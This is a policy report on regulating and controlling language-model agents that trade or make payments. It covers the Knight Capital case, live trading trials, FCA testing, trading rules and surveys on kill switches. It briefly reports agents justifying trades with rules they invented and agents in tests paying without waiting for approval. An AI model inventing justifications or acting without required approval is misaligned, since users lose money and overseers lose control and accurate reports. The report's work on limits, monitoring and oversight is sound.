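An agent's record of clean payments applies only to the combination of model, prompt and tools that was tested, because even a small edit can change its behaviour. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes tests run before the agents were launched with users' money. Moving a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first raised the share of the agents' written reasoning that mentioned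 fees from 3% to 74%, although the wording, model and market were the same.

Another prompt edit backfired. The team added figures for how often agents at each activity setting should hold back, and the agents treated these as targets. Agents at the highest setting then traded less often than those at the middle one, on 8.3% of their turns compared with 10.7%. The team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks, then froze the prompt, model and checks for the whole 21-day live run. Without the freeze, the run would have mixed records from several versions of the agents.

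Replacing the model can matter as much. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live comparison of trading agents, one agent made 3.79% on a stock when it ran on GPT-4.1 and lost 6.89% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. A single stock is weak evidence about which model trades better, but the agent's profit with GPT-4.1 did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4.

A new tool lets the agent do things that its old record doesn't cover. If the invoice agent can now edit suppliers' bank details, 10,000 clean payments don't show whether it will edit those details correctly.

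Suppliers can change a model without notice, and the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) also records this complaint. A firm should therefore pay for a fixed version where it can, and its software should check the version before each payment.

After a change, the company can test the new version on the old record, which contains real invoices with known correct payments. Running 10,000 of them at 10p each costs £1,000. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is again 0.03% for bills of that kind, provided the developers did not use the same invoices to write the new prompt. A short live trial at the £100 cap can then test parts the old invoices don't cover, such as the bank connection and the agent's response to new frauds.

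### Knight Capital's missing server

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after installing new software, even though the new software itself worked. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The software was for Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Engineers had added code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. To switch on the new code, they reused a marker that had once activated an old function, Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to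 another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

From 27 July, Knight's staff installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

At about 8:01 on 1 August, a Knight system began sending staff emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

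After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. A separate price control did not apply to orders that had arrived before the opening.

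Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg started running on those too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short $3.15 billion of others, meaning it sold shares it did not own. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

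On average, the unwanted position grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a hard block at $2 million would have stopped it within roughly the first second. If Knight had then lost about 7% of the smaller position, as it did of the actual one, the loss would have been around $140,000.

A test of the new code alone would have passed, since the code ran correctly wherever Knight had installed it. Such a test does not cover what is installed on each machine, whether staff read the warnings, whether the limits can block an order, or what happens when someone restores the old version. For the invoice agent, the payment limiter can refuse calls from any copy whose model version, prompt or tool list differs from the approved one. Before the live trial, the company can also send a false alarm to see who responds, and practise restoring the previous version. In a real incident, staff should press the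 kill switch before looking for the cause.

Installing the code in stages did not help Knight. The exchange's programme started only on 1 August, so the code probably handled no orders of the new kind before then.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after trading resumed on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not check whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

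### Six models with $10,000 each

In Prediction Arena, six models each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Software outside the models prevented them from borrowing, transferring money between accounts or putting more than 15% of an account into one market. From 9 February they also traded with real money on a second exchange, Polymarket, where they had a far wider choice of markets.

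| Model | Kalshi return, 8 weeks | Largest drawdown on Kalshi | Polymarket return, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 16.3% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 30.9% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 18.4% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 30.8% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 30.8% | No trades |

Every model lost money on Kalshi, 24% on average. Depending on the model, 71% to 97% of the bets held to the end were about the weather, so the results mostly measure weather forecasting. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models lost less on Polymarket because they chose better markets or because prices were more favourable. Either way, an agent's record on one exchange was a poor guide to its results on the other.

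Four newer models did paper trading for three days in March. On Kalshi, their returns ranged from −4.1% to +1.2%, but none made more than 46 trades there. Because the test used different models and was so short, it cannot show how paper results differ from real ones.

Grok 4.20's results show the risk of raising an agent's caps because it has made a profit. By 6 February, after 17 days of correct forecasts, its account was up 15.5%. On 11 February several related bets lost at once, and the account fell by 9% in less than six hours. It ended the trial down 20%.

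The 15% limit applied to each market separately, so seven related bets of that size could use up a whole account. A second cap on related bets combined would have addressed this. A loss limit would have helped all six models. Each would have saved about $600 to $2,100 if it had stopped at a 10% loss and closed its positions near that level.

### Agents trading users' own funds

The agents that Barton and colleagues ran with users' money did worse. From late February to mid-March 2026, 3,505 funded accounts traded 12 memecoins, crypto tokens that usually have no business behind them. The median account returned 49% of what its owner had put in, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Yet in total, users withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited. Perhaps the larger accounts lost proportionally less, or owners took out money that their agents had never traded. Fees of 2.3% on roughly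 $20 million in trades also took about $460,000.

The run went well technically. The agents could not withdraw money or change their own settings, and software outside the model enforced a maximum trade size. The company reported that 99.9% of the trades that passed its checks settled successfully. A firm that counted only failed transactions in a live trial would have seen reason to widen the release while the typical user was losing half their money. For a trading agent, the firm also has to set a level of loss after fees at which the trial stops.

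A fault that earlier tests had seemed to fix also appeared again in the live run. Before launch, agents justified 57% of their sales with trading rules they had made up, and Barton and colleagues reduced this to 3% by rewording the prompt. In live trading, invented information appeared in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. The two measures are not identical, but the low rate in testing clearly did not guarantee a similarly low rate in live trading.

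A wider release adds settings that the trial users never chose. In the company's later group, the exchange or its paper-trading equivalent forcibly closed 205 of 6,400 positions because losses had used up too much of the deposit. Of these, 128 belonged to trend-following agents set to the maximum trading frequency, which held only 11% of all positions. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no forced closures in 411 positions. A firm can start by offering only the combinations it has tried, then add others one at a time.

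Controls can also fail during a release. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions in this group opened without their protective exit orders because the software had reached a quota. Rejecting any purchase whose exit order failed would have been safer.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

British firms can apply to run a live trial through the FCA's AI Live Testing. The regulator's staff and Advai, a company that tests AI systems, support the firms that are selected. Applicants need a product ready for live use. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* sets out three phases, in which a firm defines the problem, has its testing framework checked, and then tests and evaluates the system.

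The first group consisted of Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. A second group began testing in April 2026 and includes Aereve, Coadjute, Barclays, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows), UBS and Palindrome (FCA, 2026). Their projects include investment support, credit-score information, anti-money-laundering checks and payments by agents, and most of these systems do not need to move money.

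GoCardless, which collects bank payments for businesses, ran the payment trial. Its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes an agent in a chat window that answers a donor's questions about the charity Trussell and sets up a regular donation by Direct Debit. The donor then confirms the payment in a checkout inside the chat. The service went live in September, and GoCardless (2026) reports that it added one-off payments in October. Because the donor authorizes the payment, the trial is better evidence about the checkout than about an agent that spends without approval.

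On 19 October, the FCA published its first observations of good and poor practice from this year's testing, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA's evaluation of AI Live Testing is due in the first quarter of 2027.

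## Which controls do regulators require, and how many firms have them?

American and European law already requires trading firms to put hard limits on automated orders. Lawmakers wrote those rules for conventional trading programs, but they also cover a language model's orders, because they apply regardless of how the firm decided on an order. Almost everything regulators have published specifically about AI agents is guidance, which creates no new duties. In surveys, few firms report letting agents trade or make payments, and the surveys barely measure whether those firms could stop an agent that went wrong.

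### Binding rules for trading firms

The main American rule is the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers send orders through the broker's connection. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade this way without checking the orders first.

A broker's software must now refuse any order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also refuse orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so it cannot rely on a customer's assurance that an agent is safe. The broker sets each threshold, and its chief executive certifies every year that the controls comply with the rule.

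The European Union's rule, Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589), is more detailed. It has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. A language model that writes its own orders fits this definition. Britain kept a version of RTS 6 when it left the EU.

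| Control | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Credit or capital thresholds; checks on price, size and duplicates | Price limits; maximum order value and volume; limits on messages and on repeated executions |
| Kill switch | No explicit requirement | Ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Monitoring | Immediate reports of executed trades to surveillance staff | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
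| Testing | Regular review of the controls | Tests in an environment separate from live trading; yearly stress tests at twice the recent peak |
| Controlled deployment | No explicit requirement | Preset limits on instruments, orders, positions and trading venues |

The EU's limit on repeated executions suits agents especially well. Once a strategy has run a preset number of times, the firm's system must switch it off until a designated staff member switches it on again. A limit of 20 repeats would stop the looping agent described earlier after 12 minutes, and the agent could not restart itself.

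The testing requirement suits language models less well. A firm must test that its algorithm keeps working in stressed markets and does not behave in unintended ways. Passing these tests is weaker evidence of how a language model will behave than of how a short program with fixed rules will, so the preset limits at launch matter more.

RTS 6 also requires that a person designated by senior management authorize each substantial update to an algorithm. A new language model inside a trading agent would presumably count as a substantial update. But if the supplier replaces the model without telling the firm, nobody at the firm will know there is an update to authorize.

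Neither rule does much to protect a retail customer from a bad agent. The customer is not an investment firm, so the duties apply to the brokers that handle the order. An American broker's credit threshold mainly keeps the customer from trading with money they don't have, so a customer with $500 in cash could still lose all of it in permitted trades. The invoice agent is outside both rules because it makes payments for an ordinary company, so the company uses the £10,000 cap and token bucket by choice.

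Even firms subject to binding rules have lacked working controls. Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight Capital in August 2012, when the firm's $2 million limit could not block any orders. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule. Citigroup was subject to Britain's version of RTS 6 in May 2022, when its London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. Two British regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. In both cases, enforcement came more than a year after the loss.

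### India's limit on orders per second

India's rules for retail traders include a rate limit. In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India set up a framework for customers who trade through their own programs, and the exchanges set the threshold at 10 orders a second. Customers must register a program with the exchange, through their broker, only if it exceeds that rate. Automated orders carry an identifying tag, and an exchange must be able to block all orders with a given tag.

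The threshold was designed for fast conventional programs and hardly restrains a language model. At 10 orders a second, an agent could send 6,000 orders in ten minutes, and the threshold does not limit the value of those orders. Agents acting together can also do damage at a much lower speed. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, 400 agents sold within about four minutes, a combined rate of fewer than two orders a second.

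The tag may be more useful if an exchange ever wants to freeze only the agents in a crash. It narrows the search for their orders, but it marks all automated orders, not just those from language models.

### Guidance on AI agents

The most widely applicable guidance is the June draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which set out 12 practices for banks, insurers, funds and other financial institutions. The FSB called them a menu from which firms could choose in proportion to their size and risks, and said it did not intend to establish an international standard. It cannot make binding rules, but national supervisors may draw on its work when they write their own.

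The board strengthened its recommendations on agents in the final version of 15 October. According to CNA, it now recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and it considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The board attributed the changes to responses to the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

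For the invoice agent, the triggers might be any payment above £1,000 and any payment to a payee whose bank details changed within the past week. The payment software should enforce them, since agents in the Bank-World tests sometimes paid without waiting for approval.

Britain's FCA published examples of good and poor practice four days later but did not propose new rules. The examples come from its supervision of firms and from schemes such as AI Live Testing, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes a recurring fault in which some firms put AI tools into use before deciding who was responsible for them, and staff had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that other firms did not adapt their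 monitoring as their systems changed. The FCA also expects firms to stress-test AI systems, keep a fallback and know how far they depend on a single model.

*UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the FCA's publication creates no new regulatory expectations, but predicts that the FCA will expect more of a firm as its AI gains autonomy. Ignoring the publication's examples breaks no rule, but a firm that does so may have trouble persuading the FCA that it met its existing duties if an agent then loses customers' money in a way the examples describe.

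The FCA plans to go beyond advice in one area, by extending its existing rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. If a rate limiter stops an agent from emptying an account, no money is lost and the firm may currently tell nobody. Reporting these near-misses could help a great deal with rare failures, because a fault that appears once in 100,000 payments might take one company two years to encounter, while a regulator receiving reports from hundreds of firms could learn of it within days.

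In late November the FCA added guidance for anyone planning to offer agents in financial services, including technology companies and social media platforms. As The Paypers explains, the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, rather than just provide information. A company that offers such an agent may need FCA authorization, even if it describes itself as a technology provider. Regulated firms remain responsible for any agent they buy from a supplier, and must understand how much autonomy it has and which controls would contain it in real time and under stress.

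The November guidance also covers banks whose customers send their own agents. The bank should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. It leaves the answers to the firms for now, so two banks could treat the same shopping agent differently.

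The FCA and three other British regulators had similarly said in a joint statement on 30 October that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organization that deploys it, Legal 500 reports. Under that principle, a firm cannot defend itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the model would do.

American bank supervisors have published less on the subject. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on models in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The revised guidance therefore covers an ordinary credit-scoring model but not an agent that can act on the score. Rule 15c3-5 still applies to any order that an agent sends to an exchange through a broker.

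Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls to match an agent's authority and potential impact, and does not expect a person to approve every action. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, a Chinese-language news report, the regulator plans to focus on whether firms set clear objectives, define which data an agent may use and what it may do, and can monitor it and step in effectively. This is similar to the FSB's approach, which asks for human approval only at set triggers.

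### How many firms let agents act

The Bank of England and the FCA published the most detailed survey of agents on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 British financial firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included the questions on agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the shares by level of autonomy. These shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

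| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. The figure in the second row is much larger, but most of those agents probably don't handle money, since the most common types were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents for trades, payments or decisions about customers, or planned to within the year.

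JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are equally cautious and do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting.

The British figures are self-reported and cover only the firms that took part. They also give each firm equal weight, however many AI systems it uses. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the systems reported and 62% of those that firms considered highly important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If one of those ten gave an agent control of payments, the total in the table would barely change, but a lot more money could be at risk.

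Hong Kong's regulator found lower use of agents in a July and August survey of 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates. HK01 reports that 30% had agents in operation and 25% were running pilots, including some for trading-related work. The gap between 30% and Britain's 80% may reflect different definitions of an agent as much as different behaviour.

### What the surveys reveal about controls

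British firms have put more effort into controls before deployment than after it. Of those that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews of their systems. A firm that reviews an agent only before launch will miss any later change in its behaviour.

Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than the ones they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, but only 24% did for systems from outside suppliers. For the most important outside systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. A contract can't block a payment, though it can oblige a supplier to announce changes and help a firm recover money afterwards.

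None of these figures shows how many firms have caps, rate limits or automatic halts for their agents. Two other surveys asked about kill switches, but their results are easy to misread.

A Wolters Kluwer survey asked 230 people who work at American banks to name the area of AI risk where their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34% named kill switches and 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker added the two figures together for its headline, which claims that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting.

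The 34% is the share of bankers who named the kill switch as their bank's weakest area, so it shows what bankers worry about but can't establish how many banks have one. Someone at a well-prepared bank still had to name a weakest area, and might have picked a kill switch that works but needs more practice. Someone at a bank with no kill switch might have picked failure reporting because that was even worse.

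IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 42% of 300 banks in 31 countries lacked a defined kill switch for AI models that cross preset boundaries, and that only 19% monitored models for behavioural drift in real time. SAS and Microsoft, which worked with FT Longitude on the research, sell AI and the tools to manage it, so they benefit if banks feel unprepared. The survey was about AI in credit and risk decisions, and 41% of the banks reported using agents. It is reasonable evidence that many banks lack a basic control for AI in general, but the share could be higher or lower among banks whose agents can move money.

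A bank that reports having a kill switch may never have tested it. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a bank needs a rehearsed plan covering who may use the switch, what triggers it, what takes over and who tells the regulator and customers. Neither survey published figures on whether firms rehearse such a plan.

Stopping an agent can cause harm too. In February, members of a group that advises the Bank of England on AI asked whether kill switches might unintentionally disrupt critical functions, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). If a bank switches off an agent that screens payments for fraud, it has to hold every payment or let them through unscreened. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, recommends stopping in steps: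 slow the agent down, restrict what it can do, require human approval, and only then shut it off. A token bucket makes the first step easy, because staff can cut the refill rate without changing the agent. But if an agent is draining an account, shutting it off immediately is safer.

Academic trading agents have fewer controls than banks' systems. Wang and Saxena found no external stop-loss or position limit in seven code releases, or in any of the 15 published designs they reviewed. These are research prototypes built to test whether a language model could trade profitably, and they do not represent the products that banks and brokers run. If an American user connected one to a real account, its orders would still pass through a broker's checks under Rule 15c3-5.

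### Are the existing rules enough?

Those who favour the existing approach argue that rules should be technology-neutral, regulating what a firm does rather than the tools it uses. The FSB's June draft notes that the board and other international bodies emphasise this approach. The trade association UK Finance took a similar position in November, when it published practices for managing AI, including agents, that avoided a one-size-fits-all model. An investment adviser with three staff and a bank with thousands of agents would struggle to follow the same detailed rulebook.

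RTS 6 sets a maximum order value and a duty to cancel orders immediately. It was written years before anyone connected a language model to a brokerage account, but both requirements apply to such a model unchanged because they are not tied to a particular technology. A rule written for one kind of AI might have become outdated when the next kind appeared.

The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned to study AI in retail finance, did not recommend AI-specific regulation when it reported in July, according to Freshfields (2026). It considered the current framework a strong foundation, but expected several parts to come under increasing pressure as AI starts to act for people. These include the rules on who needs authorization, the line between advice and general guidance, and the personal accountability of senior managers.

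Parliament's Treasury Committee was far more critical, accusing the Bank of England and the FCA in January of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Its chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe the finance sector was prepared for a major AI-related incident.

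The Bank rejected the charge in a letter dated 1 April. Breeden told the committee that the Bank shared its view of AI's broad and long-term implications but was not taking a wait-and-see approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) lists the Bank's evidence, which included analysis of how AI is changing the financial system, scenario exercises, and the work on herding described earlier. This research answers the complaint that the Bank was passive, but it did not put a new control on any agent.

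In June, Breeden herself questioned whether technology-neutral rules were still sufficient. She told a conference of central bankers in Sintra, Portugal, that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that firms could not realistically expect a person to oversee every action. She also raised the idea of market-wide kill switches. Her colleague Jonathan Hall did not call for new regulation in his November speech. He compared handing work to an agent with the old problem of delegating to people whose interests differ from one's own, and stressed governance, transparency and compliance with existing rules.

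People disagree partly because they are considering different risks. Existing trading rules already require the right kind of control for a single firm's mistaken orders. The failures at Knight and Citigroup happened because limits were missing, too loose or not connected to anything. Better enforcement would do more to prevent such failures than a new rule about AI.

The case for new rules is stronger when many agents sell at the same time, because RTS 6 and Rule 15c3-5 apply controls to each firm's orders separately. No firm can halt its competitors' agents, so an automatic halt covering all of them would need an authority with the power to require it.

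A third problem is that some of the companies involved in payments and personal agents may not be regulated at all. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA was to review the boundary of its authority within three to six months of the July report. In October its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee that the regulator was not asking for new powers and would first make full use of those it had. He thought the boundary might eventually have to move for AI tools that give financial information, and that the FCA could not settle this without society and Parliament.
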